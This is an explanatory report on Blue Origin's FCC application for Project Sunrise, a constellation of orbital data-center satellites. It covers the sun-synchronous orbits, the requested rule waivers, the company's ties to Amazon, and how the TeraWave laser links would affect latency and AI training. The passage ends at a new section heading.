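# Project Sunrise: Blue Origin's application to the FCC for 51,600 orbital data-center satellites

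## What is Project Sunrise, and who is behind it?

On March 19, 2026, the American rocket company Blue Origin asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites that would work as data centers in low Earth orbit. Blue Origin calls the plan Project Sunrise. The FCC accepted the application for review on April 17, and news coverage had reported no decision as of early December 2026.

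Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Blue Origin's rival SpaceX, had a little over 10,000 satellites in March 2026, according to the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. Project Sunrise would have about five times as many. SpaceX and the startup Starcloud have proposed even larger constellations of orbital data centers. SpaceX applied in January for up to a million satellites, under the name Starmind, and Starcloud, which is unrelated to Starmind, applied in February for up to 88,000.

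### Data centers on the ground and in orbit

A data center is a building that houses thousands of computers and the equipment that keeps them running, including a large electricity supply with backup, a cooling system, and fiber-optic lines to the rest of the internet. Email, online banking, and AI all run in data centers. When someone asks a chatbot a question, specialized chips multiply very large tables of numbers to produce every few letters of the answer. Developing a new AI model can occupy many thousands of those chips for weeks or months. One cabinet of current AI hardware can draw more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet of ordinary servers. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator has to remove, often by evaporating water.

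Building a large AI data center requires land, a grid connection as big as a town's, often a water supply, and neighbors willing to accept it. Getting these can take years. Blue Origin's *Application* (2026) bases its case on these constraints, arguing that demand for AI is growing faster than construction on the ground can supply, and that computers in orbit would add capacity without drawing on power grids or water. The company does not estimate the shortfall, and it has a financial interest in the argument because it sells rocket launches. GeekWire lists Google, Axiom Space, Aetherflux and Sophia Space among the other companies interested in orbital computing, and attributes their interest to the power and cooling limits of ground sites.

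An orbital data center puts computers on satellites. Each satellite would need solar panels for power, chips for computing, radiators to shed heat and lasers to pass data along. If a user in Ohio asked a chatbot a question, the question would travel over the ordinary internet to a ground station, up to a communications satellite, and then by laser to a satellite with free chips. The answer would come back along a similar route. The operator would pay no electricity bill and rent no land. But space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by giving off infrared radiation, and no technician is on hand to replace a failed chip.

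Satellites have carried computers for decades, mostly to run their own systems or sort the pictures they take. Selling computing to customers on Earth is new, and companies have so far tried it only on a very small scale. In 2025 Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centers, into orbit and trained a language model on it.

### Orbits, constellations and laser links

Low Earth orbit is the region of space up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Blue Origin wants to place its satellites between 500 and 1,800 km, where one lap of the Earth takes from about 95 minutes at the lowest altitude to just over two hours at the highest. A person on the ground can see any one of these satellites for at most 12 to 26 minutes, depending on its altitude, before it sets. An internet service in low orbit therefore needs many satellites, spaced so that one rises as another sets. Engineers call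 such a coordinated fleet a constellation. A computing constellation needs many satellites for the further reason that each one can carry and power only so many chips.

Operators usually arrange a constellation in rings at different angles or heights, with many satellites following one another around each ring. Each ring lies in a flat surface called an orbital plane. Blue Origin proposes roughly 300 to 1,000 satellites per plane.

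Data-center satellites need a lot of power, so the choice of orbit depends largely on sunlight. Most satellites in low orbit spend about a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. Blue Origin wants to reduce that time by using sun-synchronous orbits, which pass near both poles. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of this bulge slowly rotates the plane of an orbit. At the right tilt, the plane turns about one degree a day, or once a year, matching the Earth's motion around the Sun, so the orbit keeps the same angle to the Sun in every season. The bulge has less effect at higher altitudes, so higher orbits need more tilt. Blue Origin therefore asks for a range of tilts (97 to 104 degrees from the equator) to go with its range of altitudes.

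A sun-synchronous satellite keeps a steady angle to the Sun, but if it crosses the equator at local noon and midnight, it still passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. A dawn-dusk orbit, a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night, nearly avoids the shadow because the Sun is always to one side of the satellite. At lower altitudes, the satellite still passes through short eclipses during part of the year. In arguing that Project Sunrise would benefit the public, Blue Origin refers to "near-constant solar power" in sun-synchronous orbits generally, but only orbits close to the dawn-dusk line provide it. Other companies that want to compute in orbit value these orbits for the same reason.

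Project Sunrise's satellites would send data by laser to one another and to TeraWave, a separate communications constellation that Blue Origin is planning, which would carry the data to the ground. In these optical inter-satellite links, one satellite aims a laser beam at a small telescope on another, often thousands of kilometers away. A laser can carry much more data than a typical satellite radio, and its beam is so narrow that it rarely interferes with other signals.

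### Why a communications regulator decides

The FCC has authority over satellites because they use radio. Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place can disrupt each other's signals, so the Communications Act of 1934 gave the agency the job of licensing private transmissions. Even a satellite that moves all its customers' data by laser needs a radio link so its operators can monitor and steer it, especially just after launch or when something has gone wrong. Blue Origin requests radio frequencies only for this link, called telemetry, tracking and command.

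Although that request is modest, the FCC reviews the whole constellation, including issues that have little to do with radio. Under rules it first adopted in 2004, for example, the agency expects satellite applicants to explain how they will limit space debris. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses rocket launches separately.

FCC staff first check whether an application is complete enough to consider. If it clears this low bar, the agency lists it in a public notice as accepted for filing. When the FCC listed Project Sunrise in *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026), it reserved the right to return any of the applications if a closer look showed that they broke its rules.

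Anyone may then send in comments, and a company or group with a direct stake in the outcome may file a petition to deny, a formal request that the FCC reject the application, normally within thirty days of the notice. The applicant can respond, and the petitioners then have a short period to reply. SatNews (2026) reported that NASA submitted safety concerns on May 5. Two weeks later, the American Astronomical Society (2026), the main organization of professional astronomers in the United States, asked the FCC to reject the application.

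Finally, the FCC grants the license, usually with conditions, or refuses it. Space Bureau staff make most such decisions on the commissioners' behalf. A losing party can ask the commissioners to review the decision and can then go to court. The law sets no deadline for the FCC to decide, so a wait of several months is little indication of the outcome.

On July 22, while Project Sunrise was pending, the FCC (2026) voted to replace Part 25, the satellite licensing rules under which Blue Origin had applied, with a new set, Part 100, aiming to process applications faster. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* explains that the new rules let operators choose between two licensing routes for constellations like this one, whose satellites move across the sky instead of staying above one point on the equator. SpaceX had also applied before the change, but according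 to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, the FCC used the new rules on financial bonds when it approved SpaceX's constellation in November. Blue Origin can therefore reasonably hope for the same treatment.

### Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos and Amazon

Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000, and the company is based in Kent, Washington. It first became known for New Shepard, a small rocket that takes passengers and experiments to the edge of space and back, and it is developing Moon landers for NASA. Its orbital rocket is New Glenn, a large vehicle whose first stage can land and fly again. Blue Origin plans to launch Project Sunrise on New Glenn and credits the rocket with making orbital computing affordable. Customers are also booking it for similar work, including an order reported in SatNews' *Google Selects Blue Origin's New Glenn Rocket for 2029 AI Satellite Launch* (2026). But New Glenn was out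 of service in early December 2026, and according to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026), how soon Blue Origin can work through its orders depends partly on the rocket's return to flight.

Blue Origin has not yet run a large satellite constellation. Project Sunrise would rely on TeraWave, which is also still a plan. Bloomberg's *Blue Origin Unveils Satellite Service to Feed Data Center Demand* (2026) says its deployment is scheduled to start in the last quarter of 2027. GeekWire reports that at a conference in Italy in October 2025, Bezos called orbital data centers the "next step" in moving industry off the Earth and predicted that they would beat ground-based data centers on cost "in the next couple of decades".

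Bezos funded Blue Origin himself for 26 years (Popa, 2026, *Bezos opens Blue Origin to outside investors at last*). That ended on December 7, 2026, when the company announced that it had raised more than $10 billion in its first round of outside funding. Amazon and the AI companies Nvidia and OpenAI took part. The News International's *Nvidia and OpenAI join Blue Origin's $10 billion raise* (2026) puts the company's value at more than $140 billion, including the new money, and Seattle Flow's *Blue Origin raises over $10B in first outside funding round* reports that $2 billion of the total came from Bezos. Blue Origin is still Bezos's company. If all of the money bought new shares, the outside investors together own only about 6% of it.

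Amazon is a separate company from Blue Origin, with different owners. Bezos also founded Amazon, in 1994, but it has been publicly traded since 1997. He stepped down as its chief executive in 2021 and owns a minority of the stock. Amazon has its own satellite internet constellation, Amazon Leo, which was called Project Kuiper until November 2025. Amazon Leo's *Application for Authority to Launch and Operate a Non-Geostationary Satellite Orbit System* (2026), a filing for another constellation, describes the unit as a wholly owned subsidiary of Amazon.

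Press coverage often blurs the distinction between Blue Origin and Amazon Leo. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) states that Bezos owns both, which is wrong about Amazon Leo. Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud, more carefully described the two as "effectively controlled" by Bezos, though that too is hard to reconcile with Amazon's thousands of other shareholders. The distinction matters because Amazon Leo urged the FCC to reject SpaceX's orbital data centers shortly before Blue Origin proposed its own, and SpaceX now wants the FCC to apply Amazon Leo's petition to Project Sunrise. If Bezos directs both companies, the two filings look contradictory. If the companies are separate, the petition is not Blue Origin's work. Blue Origin could still be accused of inconsistency, because by early May it had filed its own objections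 to SpaceX's plan, which it called "profoundly disproportionate", as SatNews reported.

Some evidence suggests that Blue Origin is pursuing Project Sunrise separately from Amazon. In February 2026 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud computing business, said about computing in space that "it is just not economical", and Blue Origin filed its application the next month. GeekWire could not tell at the time whether Project Sunrise would work with Amazon's cloud business or compete with it. But the two companies have close ties, which have been growing. Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, used to run the Amazon division that developed Kuiper. On December 3, 2026, Amazon ordered 120 more New Glenn launches, to begin in 2029, and four days later it became a shareholder in Blue Origin.

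### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 21 | Blue Origin announces TeraWave, a network of more than 5,000 communications satellites |
| January 30 | SpaceX applies to the FCC for up to one million orbital data-center satellites |
| March | Amazon Leo petitions the FCC to deny SpaceX's application |
| March 19 | Blue Origin applies for Project Sunrise |
| April 17 | The FCC accepts Blue Origin's application for filing |
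| July 22 | The FCC votes to replace its satellite licensing rules |
| November 25 | The FCC approves Starmind and rejects the petitions against it, including Amazon Leo's |
| December 7 | Blue Origin announces its first outside investors, Amazon among them |

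## What exactly did Blue Origin ask the FCC to approve?

Blue Origin asked for permission to launch and operate up to 51,600 satellites within a set range of orbits, and to use two blocks of radio frequencies to monitor and steer them. It also asked the FCC to waive six of its rules. The application's main text is 13 pages long. The FCC lists the application under file number SAT-LOA-20260310-00118 and call sign S00830.

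Blue Origin asked for permission to launch up to 51,600 satellites. If the FCC also waived its deadlines, the company could build at any pace while the license lasted. Approval would not cover TeraWave, the network that is supposed to carry the data. Blue Origin applied for that separately in January, so the FCC could license the data centers and refuse the network. The company mentions "other mesh backhaul networks" as an alternative for relaying data to the ground, but it does not name any.

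### The orbits

All the orbits would be circular. Blue Origin says each orbital plane would hold 300 to 1,000 satellites, but it doesn't give the number of planes. If every plane held the same number of satellites, the constellation would need 172 planes at 300 each, or about 52 at 1,000 each.

An orbit at 1,000 km altitude is about 46,400 km around. A thousand satellites spread evenly along it would be about 46 km apart, and 300 would be about 155 km apart. Satellites at that altitude travel at 7.35 km per second, so each one would pass a given point 6 to 21 seconds after the one ahead.

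Press reports often give a much smaller separation, 3 to 6 miles (5 to 10 km), a figure that does not appear in the main text of the application. SpaceNews' *Blue Origin joins the orbital data center race* explains it as the difference in altitude between one plane and another. This fits the rest of the design, because 172 planes spaced evenly over the 1,300 km between the lowest and highest altitudes would be about 7.6 km apart. Some reports, such as AInauten's *Blue Origin also wants to put AI data centers in space*, instead describe it as the gap between satellites in the same layer. That cannot be right, because a single plane at 1,000 km would then hold between about 4,600 and 9,300 satellites.

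The choice of orbit may explain why Blue Origin would separate the planes by altitude. According to the American Astronomical Society, the satellites would cross the equator at a nominal local time of 06:00, which makes these dawn-dusk orbits. Many of the planes in an internet constellation such as Starlink can share an altitude because each can cross the equator at a different longitude. Blue Origin's planes would all have to follow the line between day and night, so each would need a slightly different altitude.

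### Why each altitude has its own tilt

The altitude of a circular sun-synchronous orbit determines its inclination, or tilt, almost exactly, so the range of inclinations in the application follows from the range of altitudes.

The Earth's equatorial bulge, which turns the orbital plane, has less effect at greater distances for two reasons. The pull of the bulge, compared with the Earth's gravity as a whole, falls with the square of the distance from the Earth's center. A satellite farther out also completes fewer laps a day, and the number of laps falls with the distance to the power 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a turning rate that falls with the distance to the power 3.5. The rate also depends on the cosine of the inclination, so the operator can make up for a greater distance with more tilt. The required inclination follows from this formula:

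cos *i* = −(*a* / 12,352 km)^3.5

Here *i* is the inclination and *a* is the distance from the Earth's center, which is the altitude plus about 6,378 km. The minus sign means that the inclination must be more than 90 degrees for the orbital plane to turn eastward, the direction in which the Sun appears to move against the stars over the year. The constant of 12,352 km combines the strength of the Earth's gravity, the size of its bulge and the length of the year. When *a* equals this constant, at an altitude of roughly 6,000 km, the cosine reaches −1, its lowest possible value, so no higher circular orbit can be sun-synchronous.

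| Altitude | Distance from Earth's center | cos *i* | Inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 6,878 km | −0.129 | 97.4° |
| 1,000 km | 7,378 km | −0.165 | 99.5° |
| 1,400 km | 7,778 km | −0.198 | 101.4° |
| 1,800 km | 8,178 km | −0.236 | 103.7° |

Each altitude requires its own inclination, so the range of 97 to 104 degrees therefore follows from the range of altitudes, rounded outward. At 1,000 km and an inclination of 97 degrees, for example, a satellite's orbital plane would turn only about 266 degrees in a year instead of the 360 it needs. A satellite that started above the line between day and night would drift, within the year, into an orbit that crosses the Earth's shadow on every lap.

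### The radio frequencies

The two blocks of frequencies are in the Ka-band, a high-frequency range that satellite internet services also use. The satellites would transmit to the ground at 18.8–19.3 GHz and receive at 28.6–29.1 GHz. They would come in several versions, with at least three antenna arrangements, but all would use the same frequencies.

The FCC allocates both blocks primarily to constellations of moving satellites that communicate with fixed points on the ground, so Blue Origin could have sought protected use of them. It instead offered to operate on a "non-interference, non-protected basis", meaning it must not cause harmful interference to other users and has no claim against them if they interfere with its signals. The company argues that it can accept these terms because steering a satellite takes little bandwidth. Each satellite would have a transmitter that can switch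 to whichever narrow channel is suitable at the time.

Blue Origin is inconsistent about how often the satellites would use their radios. In one passage, it plans no radio transmissions in normal conditions and reserves the link for emergencies and the periods just after launch and at the end of a mission. In another, it also includes routine operations. Blue Origin seems to mean that lasers would normally carry the commands and radio would supplement them where needed, which would reconcile the two passages. But the difference matters for interference, because a few hundred satellites using the band at one time are much easier to fit around other operators than tens of thousands.

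Giving up protection from interference is also a risk for Blue Origin. Operators may need the radio link most when a satellite's lasers have failed, and the link would then have to work around any other signals in the band. Being able to change channels reduces that risk, but only if a clear channel is available.

Countries also need to coordinate frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Governments submit their operators' satellite systems to the ITU, and earlier submissions generally have priority. Blue Origin had not provided the information for Project Sunrise's ITU submission when it applied to the FCC, and said only that it would do so "when appropriate".

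### The waivers and the processing round

The FCC can waive a rule for good cause. Citing two federal appeals court decisions, from 1969 and 1990, Blue Origin says that special circumstances must justify an exception and that the exception must serve the public better than the rule would. A waiver should also leave the rule's purpose intact, so each request depends largely on what that purpose is.

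Satellite companies often ask for waivers. The FCC's April 17 notice listing Project Sunrise also listed new applications from Intelsat and Astranis, two communications satellite companies, which both asked to be excused from posting a bond. In June, the FCC listed a request by Capella, which operates radar satellites, for waivers that overlap with three of Blue Origin's. The FCC can therefore learn little from the number of waivers Blue Origin requested, but some of the requests are much easier to justify than others.

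Two of the six rules, sections 25.155(b) and 25.157(c), govern processing rounds, which prevent the first company to apply for a band from shutting out everyone who applies later. Under section 25.157(c), when the FCC receives a lead application for a constellation, it normally publishes a notice with a cut-off date. Under section 25.155(b), it considers the lead application together with any competing ones filed by that date. The companies it approves then have to share the band. For Blue Origin, a round would mean waiting while rivals prepared applications and the FCC worked through all of them.

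Blue Origin argues that a processing round would serve no purpose, because a company with no claim to protection cannot keep anyone else out of the band. It cites waivers that the FCC granted to Iridium, Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Space Imaging between 2005 and 2016, and decisions between 2018 and 2024 not to open rounds for Audacy, Boeing and SpaceX. These precedents support the principle, but most involved systems with at most a few hundred satellites, so they do not settle whether 51,600 can reliably avoid interfering with other operators. Blue Origin adds that faster approval would bring the promised relief for power grids and water supplies sooner.

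The American Astronomical Society opposes this waiver until the FCC has studied how much the satellites would add to interference in the bands reserved for radio telescopes. The concern is serious, but a processing round would do little to address it, because rounds sort out satellite operators' competing claims to the same frequencies and the astronomers are worried about stray emissions in other bands. The FCC could require a study or limit emissions with or without a round.

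### The deadlines and the bond

Under the deployment milestones in Section 25.164, a company must launch half of its constellation within six years of receiving its license and the rest within nine. For Project Sunrise, that would mean launching 25,800 satellites in the first six years, or about 12 a day on average, and another 25,800 in the next three, or about 24 a day. Starlink took almost seven years to reach about 10,000 in orbit. Blue Origin would very probably miss both deadlines if the FCC enforced them and kept the license at its full size.

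If an operator misses a milestone, the FCC caps its license at the number of satellites operating on the date of the deadline, so it loses permission for the rest (FCC, 2026). The order describing this penalty concerns Amazon Leo's already licensed second-generation system. Amazon Leo must deploy half of that system's 3,212 satellites by February 10, 2032, and all of them by February 10, 2035.

Under section 25.165, the operator must also post a surety bond, which is a financial company's guarantee to pay the government a set sum if the operator misses the first milestone. The sum rises over time from $1 million to $5 million. An operator that meets the first milestone no longer needs the bond, even if it later misses the second. Even $5 million is trivial for a constellation of this size, at less than $100 per satellite. The other consequences of missing a deadline matter far more: the operator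 could lose most of its license, and competitors would know for certain how many satellites to expect.

Both rules exist to prevent warehousing, in which a company obtains rights to frequencies and leaves them unused while others wait. Starcloud, which sought similar waivers for its own orbital data centers, also quotes the FCC's aim of balancing flexibility for the operator with "a measure of certainty for other operators". Blue Origin argues that it has nothing to warehouse because it is not asking for priority in the band. If it never launched a satellite, others could use the frequencies as before.

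Blue Origin also quoted, with approval, the FCC's own doubts about the bond. When the agency proposed new satellite rules in October 2025, it suggested that recent changes to its fees had made the existing bond unnecessary for preventing warehousing. The draft order that the FCC published before its July 2026 vote would have removed the bond for constellations outside a processing round and simplified the milestones. Blue Origin's case for dropping the bond is therefore stronger if it also avoids the processing round, as it requested.

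This argument is persuasive for frequencies but applies less to orbits. Several companies want to put data centers in dawn-dusk orbits. An FCC license gives no exclusive right to an orbit, but other operators would still have to plan around satellites that might arrive in five years, in fifteen or not at all. Deadlines limit that uncertainty even when the radio frequencies are open to everyone.

### An unfinished design

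The remaining two waivers concern missing information. Under section 25.112(a), the FCC returns an application that lacks required answers or technical information, unless the applicant asks for a waiver. The rule keeps the agency and potential objectors from having to assess a proposal that omits important information. Blue Origin says the satellite design is still "being matured". It promises to revise its plan for limiting space debris as the design develops, and for now it describes its intentions and certifies that it will meet the rules.

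This is the hardest of the six requests to justify. Blue Origin can argue that it meets the purpose of the processing-round rule in another way, but here it argues mainly that the information does not exist yet. Intelsat, Astranis and Capella did not ask for this waiver, and SpaceX supplied a debris plan in the FCC's recommended format. Blue Origin might reasonably answer that no company can finalize a satellite years before building it. The FCC could then approve the application on condition that Blue Origin submit a full plan before launch, and the agency's July draft provided for conditional grants more generally. FCC staff accepted the application for review without granting the waiver.

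Section 25.114(c) requires applicants to enter technical details in an online form called Schedule S. For each orbital plane, the form has fields for the number of satellites, the inclination, the highest and lowest altitudes, the orientation of the plane and the satellites' starting positions. Blue Origin says that entering complete data for the constellation is impracticable. It submitted a sample covering the lowest and highest orbits and some in between, and argues that this sample gives the FCC the information it needs.

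The complaint about the form is fair because a full entry could involve 172 planes and tens of thousands of satellite positions. But the sample doesn't specify how many satellites would fly at each altitude. Thousands near 500 km would fly among different spacecraft than thousands near 1,500 km, and they would come down much sooner if they failed. In comments quoted by Advanced Television, NASA pointed to "the ambiguity of orbital parameters" and warned that the constellation might affect when other rockets can launch. A table of the number of satellites at each altitude would clear up much of this without requiring Blue Origin to fill in every field.

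Blue Origin also left out the satellites' mass and size, the power of their solar panels, the chips they would carry and how much computing they would do. It gave no launch schedule or number of launches. SpaceNews noted when Blue Origin filed that SpaceX and Starcloud had also provided few technical details and no schedule for their constellations. Blue Origin intends to build several versions of its satellite, so a single figure for mass or power might not describe the whole constellation even once the design is finished.

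## How would the satellites exchange data with the ground?

Project Sunrise's satellites would send customers' data by laser to the TeraWave satellite network, which would relay it to the ground by radio or laser. Blue Origin has not launched any TeraWave satellites. Sending data to orbit and back would typically add less than a tenth of a second to a chatbot's response time. At TeraWave's planned speeds, the links would be much better suited to handling separate AI requests than to training one large model across many satellites.

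### TeraWave's design

Blue Origin announced TeraWave in January 2026 as a network of 5,408 satellites in two layers. The lower layer would have 5,280 satellites, orbiting at 520 to 540 km according to NASASpaceflight's *TeraWave enters the scene with lasers and game-changing data speeds* (2026). The other 128 would occupy five shells between 8,000 and 24,200 km in medium Earth orbit, the region between low orbit and the geostationary satellites at about 35,800 km.

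Customers could connect to the lower layer by radio at up to 144 gigabits per second, or to the upper layer by laser at up to 6 terabits per second, about 42 times as fast. Both speeds apply to uploads and downloads. According to Via Satellite (2026), the customers' radio links would use the Q/V-band, at roughly 40 to 50 GHz. The gateways, ground stations that connect the network to the internet, would use the E-band, at 71 to 86 GHz.

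Blue Origin describes 144 Gbps as the speed available to each customer, while NASASpaceflight treats it as the capacity of each satellite. If NASASpaceflight is right, customers under the same satellite would share that capacity, and the lower layer could carry at most about 760 Tbps in total.

Blue Origin wants TeraWave to serve tens of thousands of businesses, data centers and government users, and Kratos reports a limit of about 100,000 customers. The company's product page suggests using the network to move data between sites and cloud services, and to keep critical services running when a fiber line fails. Project Sunrise would share the network with these customers. It would have about ten satellites for every TeraWave satellite in the lower layer and 400 for every one in the upper layer. If 400 satellites shared one 6 Tbps link, each would get 15 Gbps. A TeraWave satellite is unlikely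 to carry hundreds of laser terminals, so many Sunrise satellites would probably have to send their data through a connected neighbor.

### Licensing and construction

The FCC accepted the TeraWave application for review on February 27, 2026, and news coverage had reported no decision by early December. Blue Origin was evidently more willing to accept a deadline for this network than for the data centers. It requested six waivers for TeraWave, but none for the deployment milestones or the bond, both of which it wants the FCC to waive for Project Sunrise. Under the rules in force when it applied, the company would have to launch 2,704 TeraWave satellites within six years of receiving a license.

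Blue Origin also asked the FCC to waive section 25.155(b), one of the rules on processing rounds. In June, however, the FCC opened a round for frequencies from 37.5 to 51.4 GHz, as The Journal of Space Commerce's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* reports. That range includes the frequencies TeraWave would use for its customers. If the FCC refuses the waiver, Blue Origin may have to share those frequencies with any other companies the FCC approves.

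Blue Origin plans to start deploying TeraWave in the fourth quarter of 2027, but its announcement did not include a completion date. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* still gave the same start date in October 2026. Early that month, Blue Origin chose Hutto, Texas, for a $555 million campus that will support TeraWave manufacturing. *Blue Origin to bring 2,000 jobs to Hutto* (Shoop, 2026) reports that staff were on site by November 10 and that the company was hiring, but it still had to fit out existing buildings and construct others. The first planned deployment was then about a year away.

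The Hutto campus will also expand production for Quartz, Blue Origin's network of ground stations. By August the company had installed and tested three stations, in Bermuda, New Zealand and Australia, and planned to reach nine sites by the end of the year. Blue Origin offers Quartz to many kinds of space missions, so these stations are weak evidence of progress on TeraWave's own gateways.

### The path of one request

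Suppose someone in Ohio asks a chatbot a question at noon in late March, and a Sunrise satellite at an altitude of 1,000 km answers it. One plausible route would be:

1. The question travels 500 km through optical fiber to a TeraWave gateway.
2. The gateway sends it by radio to a TeraWave satellite 530 km above the ground. The satellite is partway down the sky, so the signal covers 1,000 km.
3. TeraWave satellites pass the question by laser toward the line between day and night, where the Sunrise satellites fly. At that hour, the nearest part of the line is close to the North Pole, about 6,000 km away at the satellites' altitude.
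4. The last TeraWave satellite sends the question by laser to a Sunrise satellite with free chips, another 1,000 km away.
5. The chips compute the answer and send it back along a similar route, a few words at a time.

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in space and 200,000 in fiber, which gives these delays:

| Part of the route | Distance | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fiber to the gateway | 500 km | 2.5 ms |
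| Radio to TeraWave | 1,000 km | 3.3 ms |
| Lasers between TeraWave satellites | 6,000 km | 20 ms |
| Laser to the Sunrise satellite | 1,000 km | 3.3 ms |
| Total | 8,500 km | about 29 ms |

The round trip would take about 58 milliseconds. Around sunrise or sunset in Ohio, Sunrise satellites would pass almost overhead, which would nearly eliminate the 6,000 km stretch and cut the round trip to about 18 milliseconds. A round trip by fiber to a data center 1,000 km away takes 10 milliseconds.

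TeraWave's higher-bandwidth laser service would have a longer delay because its satellites are much higher. A round trip to the same Sunrise satellite through the lowest shell, at 8,000 km, would take at least 105 milliseconds, including the fiber. Through the highest shell, it would take at least 320 milliseconds.

These figures cover only the time the signal spends traveling. Each satellite along the way also has to read the data's destination and forward it, which takes a fraction of a millisecond on a quiet network but longer when data has to queue. Computing usually takes much longer. A chatbot often needs a few tenths of a second to begin its answer and several seconds or more to finish, so few users would notice another 58 milliseconds. But an AI agent that had to fetch information from the ground 100 times in a row would be delayed by about six seconds.

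### What limits the laser links

A laser terminal encodes data in a beam of infrared light and sends it through a small telescope. A beam from a telescope 10 cm wide would spread to a few tens of meters across after 1,000 km, and a receiving telescope of the same size would catch roughly one part in 100,000 of the light. At 5,000 km, the beam would be five times as wide and the receiver would catch 1/25 as much light, so the operator would need a stronger laser, a larger telescope, or a lower data rate.

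The beam is also hard to aim. An error of a thousandth of a degree would put it 17 meters off target at 1,000 km. The light takes 3.3 milliseconds to cover that distance. In that time, a satellite crossing at 7 km per second moves about 23 meters, so the sender has to aim ahead of it. To make contact, one terminal sweeps its beam across the area where the other should be, until the other detects the light and sends its own beam back. Fast-moving mirrors then keep the two beams aligned despite the satellites' vibrations.

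Neighboring Sunrise satellites in the same plane would keep nearly the same distance and angle from each other, so their links would be fairly easy to maintain. Links to TeraWave's lower layer would be harder, because satellites in different orbits move in and out of view and each link would last only minutes. The Earth's curvature also limits the length of a link. Two satellites at 530 km can be at most about 4,800 km apart before the beam between them dips into the atmosphere, so the 6,000 km stretch in the example would need at least two links.

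Links between satellites are above the weather, but thick cloud blocks a laser beam to the ground. A customer with a single optical ground terminal could lose its 6 Tbps connection for hours. If it also had a radio terminal, it could fall back on radio at 144 Gbps. Radio at TeraWave's frequencies passes through most cloud but weakens in heavy rain. An operator can reduce optical outages by building several ground stations far enough apart to have different weather. If each of four sites is cloudy 40% of the time, and their weather is unrelated, all four are cloudy at once about 2.6% of the time, or nine days a year.

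### Training one model or answering many requests

AI companies use chips mainly for training and inference, which make very different demands on a network. In training, they use large amounts of data to repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Thousands of chips usually work on the same model and have to exchange results constantly. In inference, the finished model answers requests. Each request is independent of the others, so a satellite that can hold the whole model can work alone.

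Starcloud trained a language model in orbit on one H100 chip, which did not have to exchange data with other satellites. Training a leading model would probably take many satellites.

If each satellite held a full copy of a trillion-parameter model and trained it on different data, the satellites would have to average their adjustments after every step to keep the copies identical. At two bytes per parameter, the adjustments come to 2 terabytes. In a common method that passes the data around a ring, each satellite sends about twice that amount, or 32 terabits. This would take 222 seconds over a 144 Gbps link and about 5 seconds over a 6 Tbps link. The computing in each step of a large training run typically takes a few seconds to a few tens of seconds, so with the slower links the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

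The distance between the satellites matters much less. Neighboring satellites in the same orbital plane would be 46 to 155 km apart at an altitude of 1,000 km, and light crosses that distance in 0.15 to 0.5 milliseconds. The averaging method sends data around the ring about twice, which adds only 0.3 seconds per step.

Memory is another obstacle, because training often needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For this model, that comes to 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. If one satellite could not carry that much memory, Blue Origin would have to divide each copy of the model between several. Splitting individual calculations between satellites would be impractical, because a single H100 can send 3.6 Tbps to the chips beside it, and two sending at that rate would exceed the capacity of a 6 Tbps link.

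A better method would divide the model's layers, or processing stages, among the satellites, with each satellite passing its results to the next. If a training step processes 10 million word fragments and the model produces 16,000 two-byte numbers for each, every satellite would send about 2.6 terabits to its neighbor. That would take 18 seconds at 144 Gbps, but less than half a second at 6 Tbps.

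Satellites tens of kilometers apart could therefore train a large model together if the links between them carried several terabits per second. Slower links might be enough with newer methods such as DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. Combining them every 500 steps would reduce the average wait per step at 144 Gbps from 222 seconds to less than half a second. But each group would need enough memory for the whole model, and the trained model can be worse when there are many groups.

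Inference would be much easier to run in orbit. At one byte per parameter, the finished model would take up 1 terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s with a little room left for users' conversations. A 1,000-word answer is only about 6 kilobytes, so a 144 Gbps link could in principle carry 3 million answers per second, or about 1,800 ten-megabyte video clips. Work on very large files stored on the ground would be less suitable, because the files would have to travel to orbit first.

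Sending a new 1-terabyte model to one satellite at 144 Gbps would take 56 seconds, but sending it to all 51,600 in turn over the same link would take 33 days. To shorten this, Blue Origin could use many links at once or have the satellites copy the model from one another.

Blue Origin presents Project Sunrise as capacity for AI in general. The FCC's summary of the application describes the constellation only as "a data center in space". Neither description distinguishes training from inference, but Blue Origin would have good reason to begin with inference if it starts with TeraWave's planned links.

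### If TeraWave is late

Blue Origin would need TeraWave or a substitute to sell the Sunrise satellites' computing, though it could launch and steer the satellites without either. The 500 MHz of spectrum it requested for telemetry could physically carry a few gigabits per second, enough for tens of thousands of text answers, but Blue Origin would need further FCC permission to use it for customers' data.

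TeraWave could easily be late. TeraWave and Project Sunrise both depend on New Glenn, which has not yet returned to flight. Amazon also ordered launches on the rocket in December for more than 5,000 Amazon Leo satellites, according to Telecompaper's *Amazon Leo commits to Blue Origin launches, builds new satellite factory*.

Project Sunrise would not need all of TeraWave to begin work, however. A satellite at 8,000 km is in view of about 28% of Earth's surface at any moment, compared with 4% for one at 530 km. A few satellites in the upper layer, with laser stations in several climates, could connect an early group of Sunrise satellites to the ground, though users would have to accept a longer delay.

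The application also allows the satellites to send data through other networks. Starlink and Amazon Leo both use lasers between their satellites and could in principle relay the data. Switching to one of them should not require new radio frequencies for the Sunrise satellites, since they would still communicate with the relay by laser. But Blue Origin would have to fit compatible terminals before launch and reach a commercial agreement with the network's owner. Starlink's owner, SpaceX, plans to sell orbital computing itself.

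## Would computing in orbit save energy and water?

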